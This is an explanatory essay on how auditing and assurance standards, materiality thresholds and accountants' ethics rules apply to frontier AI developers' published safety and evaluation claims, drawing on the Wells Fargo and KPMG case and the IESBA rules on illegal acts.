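# Auditing AI safety and evaluation claims when the harm is public and the financial effect is small

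## What an audit checks, and how materiality leaves out public harm

An audit is an independent check on a claim that one party makes and others rely on. The most familiar kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Managers prepare the accounts, an outside accounting firm tests them, and shareholders and lenders read the firm's opinion. Auditors look only for errors large enough to change the decisions of people who use the accounts. The profession calls this threshold materiality.

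Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also publish safety claims. These are statements about what their systems can do in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking, how well their safeguards hold, and whether they have kept their own safety commitments. Many of these claims rest on evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do or tends to do, reported as results under stated conditions. A false safety claim could expose the public to great harm while costing the developer very little. Whether an auditor would have to act on it depends on what the auditor agreed to check and on how auditors measure importance.

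### The parts of an assurance engagement

The audit of accounts belongs to a wider family of work that accountants call assurance engagements. The general form appears in the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many countries adopt.)

Suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses 99% of requests for help with making a pathogen. In an audit of this claim, the developer is the responsible party. The model's behaviour is the underlying subject matter, and the 99% figure, the result of measuring that behaviour, is the "subject matter information". The criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement, including which requests go into the test, how hard the testers try to get round the refusals, and what counts as a refusal.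 The practitioner is the outside person or firm that gathers evidence about the figure and gives a written conclusion on it. The intended users are those the practitioner expects to rely on that conclusion, perhaps a government agency or a hospital that wants to buy the system.

Much depends on the criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to users. If the criteria are unsuitable and cannot be fixed, the practitioner must decline to treat the job as assurance unless the law requires it, and even then may not claim to have followed the standard. The same rule applies if a client limits the scope so tightly that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a conclusion. The need for suitable criteria is a real obstacle for AI. If the developer's test set contains only crude requests that any model would refuse, the 99% may be calculated correctly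 but based on unsuitable criteria.

The IAASB defines a misstatement as any difference between the reported information and what proper measurement under the criteria would have given. Misstatements can be deliberate or accidental, in numbers or in words, and they include omissions. A developer that ran the refusal test five times and published only the best run may have misstated the result if the criteria require all the runs.

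A practitioner can give a conclusion with either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion that the claim is right in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. To give reasonable assurance on the refusal figure, a practitioner would have to understand the developer's internal controls over its preparation and test whether those controls work wherever the conclusion relies on them. For limited assurance, they need only consider the process the developer used to produce the figure. Even then, a practitioner who finds a sign of material misstatement must keep gathering evidence until they can determine whether the figure is materially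 misstated.

### Four roles

People use "auditor" loosely for at least four jobs, which differ in what they cover and who hears the result.

| Role | What the person examines | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor of the accounts | Annual financial statements | Shareholders and other users of the accounts |
| Assurance practitioner | Another claim with suitable criteria, under ISAE 3000 | The intended users of that claim |
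| Technical evaluator | A model's capabilities or safeguards | Usually the developer that commissioned the test |
| Internal auditor | The company's own governance, risk management and controls | The board |

Technical evaluators are the newest of these. METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for skill at cyberattack. They take measurements themselves, whereas an assurance practitioner usually tests a measurement that somebody else has made and reported. ISAE 3000 also allows direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring. The practitioner need not be an accountant, but anyone who claims to comply with the standard must follow rules on ethics, independence and quality control at least as demanding as the accountants' own. An evaluator can also work as an expert for the practitioner, who must then assess the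 evaluator's competence and objectivity.

Internal auditors see the most because their role is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information, and their reports go to the board. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects signatories to assign responsibility for assurance over how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extended beyond particular technical claims to governance, organisational controls or compliance with their own safety frameworks. A developer could therefore have a clean audit opinion, a security certificate and a favourable outside evaluation without anyone having checked that its public safety claims match its internal test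 records.

### How auditors set a financial threshold

Under the IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), known as ISA 320, auditors judge financial materiality by the financial information that users of the accounts need. A footnote cites the accounting framework's view that, for a business run for profit, accounts that meet investors' needs will also satisfy most of the needs of other users that accounts can satisfy. Hong Kong's edition of the standard, the HKICPA's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2024), likewise allows the auditor to assume that users make reasonable economic decisions based on the accounts. People who live near a laboratory and will never own a share in the developer have no separate place in this scheme, which considers them only if they use the accounts.

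In practice, auditors set materiality as a percentage of a benchmark they choose. CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its practicalities* gives common ranges of 0.5% to 1% of revenue, 1% to 2% of total assets, 2% to 5% of net assets, and 5% to 10% of profit after tax, with the lower figures for riskier clients. The standard fixes no percentage, but its guidance, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer and notes that percentages of revenue will normally be lower. The figure also matters after planning. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, a study of the thresholds auditors actually set, treats it as the foundation for later judgments about individual accounts, proposed corrections and errors.

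A number alone does not settle the question. In the 1990s some American companies were making small deliberate misstatements to manage their reported earnings and defending them as immaterial. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, responded with the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). They accepted a 5% rule of thumb as a first step and rejected it as a last one. The legal test, which they took from the Supreme Court, is whether a reasonable investor would see the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. They listed nine considerations that may make a small misstatement material:

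- whether the item allows precise measurement or rests on an estimate
- whether the error masks a change in earnings or another trend
- whether it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- whether it turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse
- whether it concerns a part of the business that management has called important
- whether it affects compliance with regulation
- whether it affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts
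- whether it raises managers' pay
- whether it conceals an unlawful transaction

The entries on regulation and on unlawful transactions apply to safety failures only in a limited sense, because every item on the list concerns a misstatement in the accounts. A false figure in a safety report on a developer's website is not an entry in the accounts, so the list does not apply to it. Announcing the bulletin, the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, described it as a reminder to think carefully about an item's impact on investors. The qualitative factors help the auditor assess investors' interests more precisely, but they do not add anyone else's interests to the assessment. The bulletin also concerns accounts filed with the SEC, so it may not cover a privately held developer.

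### A $3 million fine against a $200 million threshold

Take an invented developer with revenue of $40 billion. Its auditor sets materiality at 0.5% of revenue, the bottom of the common range:

0.005 × $40 billion = $200 million

The developer has stated publicly that its latest model failed a set of tests for helping with biological weapons, but the model passed several of them, and the safety team knew. A regulator finds out and fines the company $3 million. (Illinois, among others, has enacted penalties for frontier developers.) The fine is 1.5% of the materiality threshold and 0.0075% of revenue. It would take 67 such fines in a year to exceed the threshold.

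The fine would still be far below the threshold if the auditor used pre-tax profit as the benchmark. If the company earned $2 billion before tax and the auditor used 5% of that, the threshold would fall to $100 million and the fine would be 3% of it.

Comparing the fine with the materiality threshold overstates what the audit can catch, because the threshold applies to errors in the accounts and here there may be none. If the company pays the fine and records it as an expense, the accounts are correct. The only false document is the safety statement, on which the auditor gave no opinion. If the company instead hid the fine under consulting fees, the accounts would contain a $3 million misstatement that conceals a breach of the law, and the SEC staff's qualitative factors could make it material despite its size. The auditor therefore has stronger grounds to challenge a developer that hides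 a fine than one that deceives the public but records the fine correctly.

### Indirect routes into the audit

Safety failures can still reach the auditor of the accounts by other paths.

The broadest way for public harm to enter a financial audit is as a contingent liability, a possible future cost such as a lawsuit. Accounting rules make companies provide for losses that are probable and that they can estimate, and disclose some that are less certain. An auditor who learned that a false safety claim might bring $500 million in lawsuits would have to take it seriously. But these rules cover only what the company might have to pay. A small rise in the chance of an epidemic, spread over millions of people, gives nobody grounds to sue until an epidemic happens, and perhaps not then if no one can trace it to the AI model. Someone must also have recognised the exposure. Auditors ask managers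 and the company's lawyers about legal claims, and nobody will have made one over a false statement that only the safety team knows is false.

Auditors also consider whether the company is a going concern, meaning that it can stay in business for roughly the next year. A revised version of the international standard on this, ISA 570, applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to Ciferi's vendor guide *IAASB 2026 updates*. A ban on the developer's main product, or the loss of its largest customers after a scandal, could put its survival in question, but a $3 million fine could not. The test protects people who would lose money if the company failed, but a rich company can do a great deal of damage and still stay in business.

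Managers who lied about a weapons test might also lie about revenue, so their integrity matters to the audit. The SEC staff has said that intent does not by itself make a misstatement material, though it may be significant evidence that the misstatement is material. An auditor who doubts the managers can rely less on their explanations, test more transactions and, in a bad case, resign. These steps protect the accounts but don't correct the safety statement or warn the people it misled. US law does, however, require the auditor to report illegal acts to the board's audit committee, even when their effect on the accounts is immaterial.

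The last way a safety claim could come to the auditor's attention is by being repeated in the annual report. Alongside the accounts, annual reports contain pages on strategy, risk and products, which auditors call "other information". The auditor reads these pages for conflicts with the accounts and with what the auditor learned during the audit. ISAE 3000 has a parallel concept for other assurance work, the "misstatement of fact", which covers a false statement that is unrelated to the subject of the engagement but might undermine the credibility of the whole document. But the auditor reads these pages without testing the claims in them, and an auditor who has never seen the evaluation logs has little to compare a safety claim with. Developers can also publish their safety claims in separate documents, which the auditor has no reason to read.

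Auditing research that is specifically about AI draws the same boundary. In *Auditing Financial Statements of Clients Using High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a master's thesis on the four largest audit firms, Hadaoui (2026) counts a client's AI as relevant to the audit when it could plausibly contribute to a material misstatement in financial reporting. By that definition, a credit-scoring model that distorts a bank's loan provisions is relevant, but a chatbot that gives out instructions for making weapons is relevant only if it could also lead to a material misstatement.

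### Impact materiality

The main alternative in use comes from European sustainability reporting. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires large companies to report under a principle called double materiality. They must cover matters that affect their own finances and matters in which they affect people or the environment, whatever the consequence for the company. Under the second part, called impact materiality, the test is the harm that a model able to help with biological weapons could do, not the $3 million fine.

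An amending directive known as Omnibus I took effect on 18 March 2026 (DLA Piper, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, 2026). It narrows the CSRD to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, counting only EU turnover for non-European groups (Regulation Tomorrow, *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification*, 2026). The revised reporting standards, which apply to financial years from 2027, keep double materiality but cut the mandatory data points by more than 60%. Groups with a parent outside the EU will first report in 2029, covering 2028, under a separate standard still in draft (Mondaq, *Revised ESRS And Voluntary Sustainability Reporting Standards Become Final*, 2026). These would include the large American developers if they come within scope.

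Such a report may catch little of a false safety claim. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Adopts Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026), the company makes the first judgment of what is material, working down from its business model and strategy, and under certain conditions it may leave out information that would seriously prejudice its commercial position. The report now includes human rights incidents only if they are substantiated, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Adopts Revised ESRS* (2026). The revised text also forbids companies to report information that is not material, with defined exceptions. This change is meant to stop assurance providers from pressing for unnecessary disclosures, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Launches Consultation On Final Drafts Of The Revised ESRS* (2026). A practitioner who thinks a developer's list of impacts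 is too narrow can still object, but has less room to do so than before.

Someone independent must check these reports, and the international standard for this is ISSA 5000, which the IAASB issued in November 2024 for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It covers both reasonable and limited assurance and works with any suitable reporting framework. Practitioners may presume that criteria are suitable if they are set out in law or come from a recognised body after a transparent process, as staff explain in the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The standard also has detailed requirements on double materiality and on how a company chooses what to report, which is where the omission of an important harm would show up. Once ISSA 5000 takes effect, ISAE 3000 will no longer apply to sustainability work in countries that follow the IAASB, according to Accounting Today's *IAASB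 adds guidance on sustainability assurance*. A safety claim made outside a sustainability report would presumably stay under ISAE 3000.

By September 2026 the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* listed 24 jurisdictions that had adopted the standard or a local equivalent, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and Australia. In the United States, the accountants' institute is aligning its own attestation standards with it, while the regulator that oversees audits of listed companies writes separate rules. France, Spain and several other EU members are waiting for an EU standard. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the deadline for a European limited assurance standard, and on 12 November 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft that adjusts the international text. The Brussels Times'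 *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026) reported that Omnibus I removed the option of moving from limited to reasonable assurance later.

### Wider materiality and escalation triggers

Impact materiality changes what a company must report and which errors in the report matter. If the hypothetical developer had put its false claim into a sustainability report, the practitioner could treat it as a material misstatement, ask for a correction, and qualify the conclusion if the managers refused. Readers would learn of the problem when the report came out, possibly a year or more after the model's release. Impact materiality does not by itself require the practitioner to notify a regulator in the meantime.

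An escalation trigger is a stated condition that obliges an auditor to report a finding to someone beyond the managers under audit: the board, a regulator or the public. The condition might be that a published test result contradicts the developer's own records. An auditor who finds such a contradiction must report it, without first deciding how many dollars or lives it is worth. That is a large practical advantage, because there is no agreed method for weighing a small chance of mass casualties against a revenue benchmark. But the condition must be drafted well. If it is too broad, regulators will be overwhelmed with trivial discrepancies, and if it is too narrow, managers can arrange matters to avoid triggering it.

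Lawmakers can adopt either remedy without the other, but each leaves a gap on its own. If they widen materiality without adding a trigger, a serious finding stays with the managers until the report appears. A trigger alone helps only if the auditor happens to come across the problem, because an auditor who examines only the accounts has no reason to open the evaluation logs. In the invented case, that auditor would most likely have learned of the false statement from the paperwork for the $3 million fine, when the regulator already knew.

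## Wells Fargo and KPMG: known misconduct with little effect on the accounts

Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for, to get credit under the bank's sales incentive scheme. The bank settled with regulators in September 2016. That October, Elizabeth Warren and three other senators wrote to the bank's auditor, KPMG (U.S. Senate, 2016). They cited more than a million unauthorised deposit accounts, over 560,000 fraudulent credit card applications and 5,300 dismissed employees. KPMG had audited the bank in all five years and each time had concluded that the bank's internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep its accounts accurate, was effective. The senators asked whether KPMG had known of the misconduct and, if so, whether it had told the bank's top executives.

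KPMG's chairman and chief executive, Lynne Doughtie (2016), replied on 28 November that KPMG had known of incidents involving the improper sales practices. The audit team had interviewed the bank's chief auditor, internal investigators and lawyers, and had read regulators' reports. The bank had begun its own investigation in Southern California in 2013 and eventually dismissed several branch managers and other staff. In 2015 the City Attorney of Los Angeles sued the bank, and the bank hired an outside consultant to review its whole sales incentive programme. KPMG followed the lawsuit and read the consultant's report. Doughtie cited no message from KPMG telling the bank's executives about the practices. She said KPMG had identified nothing it knew that the executives did not already know.

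### Why the accounts barely moved

Suppose a customer keeps $1,000 in a current account. To meet a sales target, an employee opens a savings account in the customer's name and moves $200 into it. The bank still owes the customer $1,000, now split into $800 and $200. Wells Fargo's balance sheet reported only total deposits, so, as Doughtie explained, the figure was the same whether the money was in one authorised account or many unauthorised ones.

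The financial statements would be wrong only where the bank charged a fee on the new account, because it had no right to that income. The consultant put such fees at less than $5 million over five years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator that led the 2016 settlement, put them at less than $2.5 million and told the bank to set aside $5 million for affected customers. Wells Fargo's net income in 2015 alone was about $23 billion. If KPMG had set materiality at 5% of that, the threshold would have been $1.15 billion, and the CFPB's estimate of five years of fees would have been about 0.2% of it.

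The fees are a poor measure of the harm to customers because they leave out the time people spent closing unwanted accounts and any damage to their credit records from card applications they hadn't made. An auditor of the bank's financial statements had no reason to measure either.

### The case for KPMG

KPMG had a good answer to the charge that it had missed the fraud. Its job was to give an opinion on the accounts and on the controls over them. It asked about misconduct, found some, worked out the effect on the accounts, and reached a conclusion that a consultant and later a federal regulator supported. It also considered who had taken part, and Doughtie wrote that none of them worked in financial reporting or could influence it. Their dishonesty therefore gave KPMG little reason to distrust the bank's financial statements.

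KPMG also had little to expose. The press had covered the 2013 investigation and the 2015 lawsuit. The board's Audit and Examination Committee had received reports describing the sales practices, and the bank's executives attended the committee's meetings.

Professional rules would have stopped KPMG from reporting the misconduct outside the bank, though Doughtie did not argue this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of US listed companies and inspects the firms that do them. Under the version of its standard *Illegal Acts by Clients* that applied to these audits, auditors were not ordinarily responsible for telling anyone beyond senior management and the board about an illegal act. Their duty of confidentiality forbade it unless the matter affected their opinion on the accounts, with a few exceptions such as a subpoena or questions from the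 next auditor.

The senators were not satisfied, and in a letter to the PCAOB (U.S. Senate, 2017) they accused KPMG of ignoring the fall in the share price, the bank's flawed corporate structure and the damage to its reputation. The shares had lost 12% in the month after the scandal broke. In the last quarter of 2016, new credit card applications were down 43% from a year earlier and new current accounts were down 40%.

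These losses do not show that KPMG's opinion was wrong, because a company can report its figures accurately and still lose customers. The point about structure is stronger. A review by the bank's independent directors had found that the leaders of its retail arm, the Community Bank, resisted outside scrutiny and played down the problem when they had to report it. They might also have kept the people who prepared the accounts from learning about likely fines and lawsuits. But the senators did not identify any wrong figure in the accounts.

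### The duties under Section 10A and AS 2405

Doughtie defended KPMG mainly on the grounds that the financial effect was small, but US law gives auditors some duties that apply regardless of size. These duties come from Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. The PCAOB's standard on illegal acts (now AS 2405, but AU 317 at the time of these audits) explains them in more detail.

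Auditors' duty to search for illegal acts covers only those that would have a "direct and material effect" on amounts in the financial statements. Tax evasion has a direct effect because it changes what the company owes. Opening a customer's account without permission affects the statements only later, if at all, through fines, lawsuits and lost business. PCAOB standards treat breaches of workplace safety, food and drug, and environmental law the same way, and an audit does not normally include procedures designed to find them. KPMG therefore had no duty to look for unauthorised customer accounts.

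An auditor has wider duties after learning of a possible illegal act. Section 10A, codified at *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1*, requires the auditor to determine whether such an act is likely to have occurred, "whether or not perceived to have a material effect" on the accounts. If it is likely, the auditor must consider the possible financial effect, including fines, penalties and damages. KPMG knew that illegal conduct had occurred, but Doughtie's letter estimates only fees, not penalties, damages or lost customers. These effects matter because, under AS 2405, an illegal payment too small to be material in itself can be material if there is a reasonable possibility that it will lead to a material liability or loss of revenue. KPMG may have estimated these effects while it followed the Los Angeles lawsuit, but Doughtie did not mention an estimate.

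The auditor must also, as soon as practicable, inform the appropriate managers and make sure that the board's audit committee is "adequately informed". This duty, too, applies whether or not the act is material. The only exemption is for acts that are "clearly inconsequential", which Section 10A does not define. *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024), a PCAOB staff paper, gives the example of an act "considered significantly less than materiality". If that were judged by money alone, it would restore the materiality test that Congress left out. Fees at 0.2% of the threshold would qualify, so an auditor might tell the committee nothing about a fraud over which 5,300 people lost their jobs. The staff paper is not a rule, however, and KPMG did not claim the exemption.

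KPMG maintained that the committee already knew. That can be enough, because the auditor has to make sure the committee is informed but does not have to inform it directly. Under AS 2405, though, the committee should hear what the act was, how it happened and how it affects the accounts. Reports of scattered incidents in Southern California would not have adequately informed the committee about misconduct by thousands of employees. Doughtie did not say how many employees or accounts the reports covered, and when she wrote, KPMG had not decided whether anyone at the bank had misled its auditors about the extent of the problem. The U.S. Senate letter of 2017 does not settle how much the board knew. The senators inferred from Doughtie's reply that the board had "extensive knowledge" of the wrongdoing, but they also cited the directors' finding that the Community Bank's leaders had minimised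 it. The board needed a warning from KPMG unless it already knew the full extent of the misconduct.

The route out of the company is much narrower, and here materiality is a condition. Under U.S. Code § 78j–1, the auditor must report its conclusions directly to the board only if all of the following are true:

- the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts
- senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the board has not made them do so
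- the auditor reasonably expects this failure to justify a non-standard audit report or its own resignation

The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to give the SEC its own report, and must do so even if it resigns. Nobody can sue the auditor privately over what it says in that report.

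KPMG never had to consider this route because it had concluded that the effect on the accounts was insignificant. Even if it had judged the effect material, that might not have been enough, because the bank could have pointed to the dismissals and the consultant's review as remedial action.

AS 2405 does leave the auditor one option when an illegal act is immaterial. The auditor may resign if the client fails to take the remedial action that the auditor thinks necessary. A listed company must report a change of auditor to the SEC on a public form, the 8-K, and according to a footnote in the PCAOB standard, the board's failure to act may be a disagreement that must be reported on that form. A resignation could therefore bring an immaterial illegal act to public notice, but the auditor is not required to resign and would lose the client by doing so.

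The same rules would apply to the auditor of a frontier developer that had listed shares in the United States or filed to list them. If that auditor learned that the developer had published false evaluation results, Section 10A would require it to inform the audit committee only if publishing them was illegal, and a statement can be false and dangerous without breaking any law. Section 10A does not apply to a developer that has neither registered securities nor filed to do so.

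### Was "immaterial" wrong, or only early?

The cost to Wells Fargo kept growing after Doughtie's letter. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, citing wider failures of governance and risk management, barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Fed lifted this asset cap in June 2025. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle investigations by the Department of Justice and the SEC into its sales practices.

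| Cost | Amount | Share of 2015 net income |
|---|---|---|
| Improper fees over five years (CFPB) | under $2.5 million | about 0.01% |
| Fines and restitution, 2016 | $190 million | about 0.8% |
| Settlement, 2020 | $3 billion | about 13% |

The 2016 figure comes from American Banker's *Lawmakers target Wells Fargo auditor over fake accounts*. The table has no row for the asset cap because accounts do not record the profit a bank would have made from growth that a regulator prohibited.

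The 2020 settlement was more than twice the $1.15 billion threshold, but that does not show that the accounts for 2011 to 2015 were wrong. US accounts need not disclose a contingent liability until a loss is at least reasonably possible, as the audit firm RSM set out in a comment letter to the PCAOB. In 2013, with an investigation in one region, few people would have predicted a $3 billion settlement. The argument for disclosure was stronger in 2015, when a city was suing and a consultant was reviewing the whole incentive programme. Even so, the 2016 penalties came to less than 1% of annual profit.

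The SEC's part of the 2020 settlement concerned a harm to investors that calculating fees would not have revealed. For years the bank had promoted its "cross-sell" figure, the number of products it sold to each household, as evidence that its strategy was working, but unauthorised and unused accounts had inflated the figure. Like a developer's safety claims, it was a measure of performance outside the audited financial statements.

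KPMG was right that the fees were immaterial, but it made that judgement too early to account for what the misconduct would eventually cost. This timing is decisive under Section 10A, because the auditor's report can lead to the SEC being notified only if the auditor concludes that the act has a material effect. While the effect is immaterial, the auditor has no duty to report the misconduct outside the company. Misconduct usually becomes expensive because a regulator has found out, and by then a report from the auditor adds little.

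KPMG told the senators in 2016 that the PCAOB had not disciplined it over these audits. In April 2017 a PCAOB spokesperson told American Banker that the regulator would review the senators' second letter and respond. The PCAOB does not appear to have since published any disciplinary order against KPMG over the Wells Fargo audits.

### The 2023 proposal to widen auditors' duties

On 6 June 2023 the PCAOB proposed to replace AS 2405, arguing that the distinction between direct and indirect effects confused investors and had limited what auditors did (PCAOB, 2023). Breaches of money-laundering or environmental rules count as indirect, yet they can bring very large fines. The proposal dropped the distinction and would have required auditors to identify the laws with which non-compliance "could reasonably have a material effect" on the accounts, assess the risk of a breach, and carry out procedures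 to find signs of one. Auditors would also have had to evaluate whether managers' remedial action was timely and appropriate, and to tell the audit committee about a possible breach and what they concluded from examining it.

The PCAOB's *Statement on Proposed New Standard Regarding Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations* argues for the change on the grounds that investors who read in an audit opinion that accounts are fair "in all material respects" expect that assurance to cover the material effects of breaking the law.

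Under the proposal, a retail bank's auditor would almost certainly have had to identify consumer protection law as relevant. KPMG would then have had to look for breaches, whereas the existing rules required it only to respond to them. But KPMG had found the misconduct anyway. The duty to evaluate the bank's remedial action and report the findings to the committee might have made more difference, because KPMG would have had to consider whether dismissing branch staff was an adequate response to a problem with the incentive scheme. The proposal still measured importance by the effect on the accounts, and the PCAOB's summary of the changes includes no new duty to inform a regulator or the public.

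The profession objected strongly. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the auditors of US public companies, argued that the proposal would turn the audit into a compliance audit or a forensic investigation. It said auditors are not lawyers and would need large numbers of outside specialists to judge breaches across many areas of law. They would in effect have to identify every law that applies to a company, which the law does not require even of the company's own managers. The Center also argued that monitoring compliance is a job for managers, that auditors who took it over would have less time for the accounts, and that the PCAOB had not quantified the costs. Two PCAOB board members, Christina Ho and Duane DesParte, dissented on similar grounds.

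The complaint that auditors would have to identify every law overstates the proposal, which covered only laws that could reasonably have a material effect. But an auditor cannot know which laws those are without first surveying many others, and the survey could be long for a company that operates in dozens of countries. The Center therefore had good reason to ask for a clearer threshold.

RSM objected to the timing because auditors would have to tell the committee about possible breaches before the accounting rules called for any provision or disclosure, when the outcome could be anything from inconsequential to material. RSM thought this would cause confusion. But an early warning has to come before the loss is probable, and one in 2013 could have helped Wells Fargo's directors.

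The Center for Audit Quality did accept that auditors could question internal audit and compliance staff more, read more of what companies publish, and inspect letters from regulators, as long as the aim was to find material errors in the current year's accounts. KPMG had done much of this at Wells Fargo, where it interviewed the chief auditor, the investigators and the banking regulators, and read the regulators' reports. These changes alone would therefore probably not have altered the outcome.

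The Center also pointed to the history of Section 10A, which began as a bill introduced in 1986, after the savings and loan crisis. The bill would have required auditors to detect and disclose illegal activities at public companies. Congress passed a much-altered version after almost a decade of criticism.

The 2023 proposal has not become a standard. The Center and business groups organised a letter-writing campaign against it, according to the NYSSCPA, New York's society of accountants. In November 2024 the PCAOB's staff issued their paper on the existing duties instead. A few days later a spokesperson said the regulator would take no further action on the proposal that year, the trade journalist Soyoung Ho reported in *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (2024). The PCAOB's leadership changed after Donald Trump's election. By May 2026 the new leaders had dropped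 nearly all of their predecessors' pending projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

Weeks later, on 23 June 2026, the PCAOB asked for public comment on its priorities and included non-compliance among the projects it might revive (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). By November, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed it as a current project again. Staff were still developing a project plan and had set no date for a new proposal. They were considering a "scalable, risk-based approach" and closer alignment with Section 10A and with the international standard on the same subject, ISA 250. Auditors still work under AS 2405, which has changed little since 1988.

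## The accountants' ethics code on illegal conduct that harms the public

Under Section 10A, an American auditor's findings can reach the regulator only when an illegal act has a material effect on the accounts. Accountants in many countries follow an international ethics code that takes account of the harm an illegal act does to people. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the code, and national bodies adopt it, sometimes with changes. Its provisions on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR) took effect in 2017.

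The ethics board wrote these rules in response to the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat in the early 2000s. According to IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026), regulators were concerned that the duty of confidentiality kept accountants from telling public authorities about illegal acts, and that auditors who came across one simply resigned. Drafting took six years. A first version, in 2012, would have required auditors to report some suspected illegal acts to an authority if the client did not. Much of the profession opposed this, and the final text permits accountants to report but does not require them to.

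### Which breaches count

Non-compliance is any act or omission, deliberate or not, that is "contrary to the prevailing laws or regulations". The offender may be the client, its board or managers, or someone working under the client's direction.

The provisions cover laws that directly affect material amounts in the accounts, such as tax law, and other laws that may be fundamental to the client's business. IESBA's examples include bribery, money laundering, data protection, environmental protection, and public health and safety. The provisions apply whether or not the client is listed, so they can cover a privately held AI developer that Section 10A does not.

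The code departs furthest from financial materiality in its definition of substantial harm. IRBA's *Proposed amendments to Non Compliance with laws and regulations*, which reproduces the 2016 text for South African auditors, covers the wider consequences for investors, creditors, employees and the general public as well as fines and lawsuits. A breach causes substantial harm if any of these groups suffers serious adverse consequences, financial or non-financial. Examples include a fraud that causes investors large losses and a breach of environmental law that endangers people's health or safety. The second example suggests that harm can count as substantial before anybody falls ill.

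The provisions exclude personal misconduct unconnected with the client's business and matters that are "clearly inconsequential". Section 10A exempts inconsequential matters in almost the same words, but the code explains how to apply the exemption. Accountants must consider the nature of the matter and its impact, financial or otherwise, on the client, its stakeholders and the public. An auditor applying this test to Wells Fargo would have had to consider the effect on customers as well as the fees.

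### From the managers to an authority

Suppose the auditor of a chemical company finds invoices suggesting that one of its plants is pumping waste into a river without a permit. The auditor must first understand what happened and may consult others in confidence. The auditor then discusses the matter with managers, normally at least one level above the people who seem involved, and with the board where appropriate. If the managers themselves seem involved, the auditor goes to the board.

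The auditor then advises the company to stop the pumping, deal with the damage, and tell the environmental regulator if the law or the public interest requires it. After that, the auditor judges the company's response. If the company commissions an investigation but keeps pumping, the auditor must decide whether the public interest requires further action, and whether a reasonable and informed outsider would probably agree with that decision. Further action can mean telling an authority, resigning, or both. Resigning does not excuse the auditor from the other steps. If the successor asks, an auditor who has left must disclose the relevant facts about the breach, even if the client objects, unless the law forbids it.

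The case for telling an authority is stronger if the breach threatens the company's licence to operate, poses a risk to financial markets, or involves products harmful to public health or safety. The decision also depends on whether an authority exists that can act, whether the law credibly protects the auditor from lawsuits and retaliation, and whether disclosure would put anyone in physical danger. The code does not override local laws that forbid disclosure.

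The code requires the auditor to raise any breach that is not clearly inconsequential with managers and, where appropriate, the board, however little money is involved. The auditor can choose whether to report it outside the company, and one who stays silent after properly considering everything has still complied with the code.

### Imminent breaches

The ordinary sequence may take weeks, which is too long if the harm is about to happen. The code therefore has a separate rule for exceptional cases, in which an accountant has reason to believe that someone is about to break a law and cause substantial harm by doing so. The accountant must consider whether to speak to the managers or the board first, but may go directly to an authority to prevent or reduce the harm.

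The rule covers accountants in every kind of role. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) explains how it applies to tax, valuation and similar work in *Exploring the IESBA Code Installment 9 of 12 NOCLAR for PAPPs*, and to a company's own employees in *Exploring the IESBA Code Installment 8 of 12 NOCLAR for PAIBs*. In both guides the accountant "may decide" to disclose immediately. The rule lets accountants go to an authority sooner, but it does not oblige them to do so, and it still requires a breach of law.

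### Auditors and accountants doing other work

Auditors have the most extensive duties because the public expects more of them. Accountants who give tax advice or check other kinds of claims have lighter duties.

| Step | Auditor of the accounts | Accountant doing other work for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the matter | Managers and, where appropriate, the board | Managers, or the board if senior managers seem to be involved |
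| Telling other accountants | Other auditors in the same group of companies, where relevant | The client's auditor, if appropriate |
| Going to an authority | Permitted after weighing the public interest | Permitted after weighing the public interest |
| Keeping a written record | Required | Encouraged |

According to IFAC, whether the second accountant should tell the auditor depends on the law, whether the accountant's own firm does the audit, and whether the board has already told the auditor. If the accountant's own firm does the audit, the accountant must normally pass the matter on within the firm.

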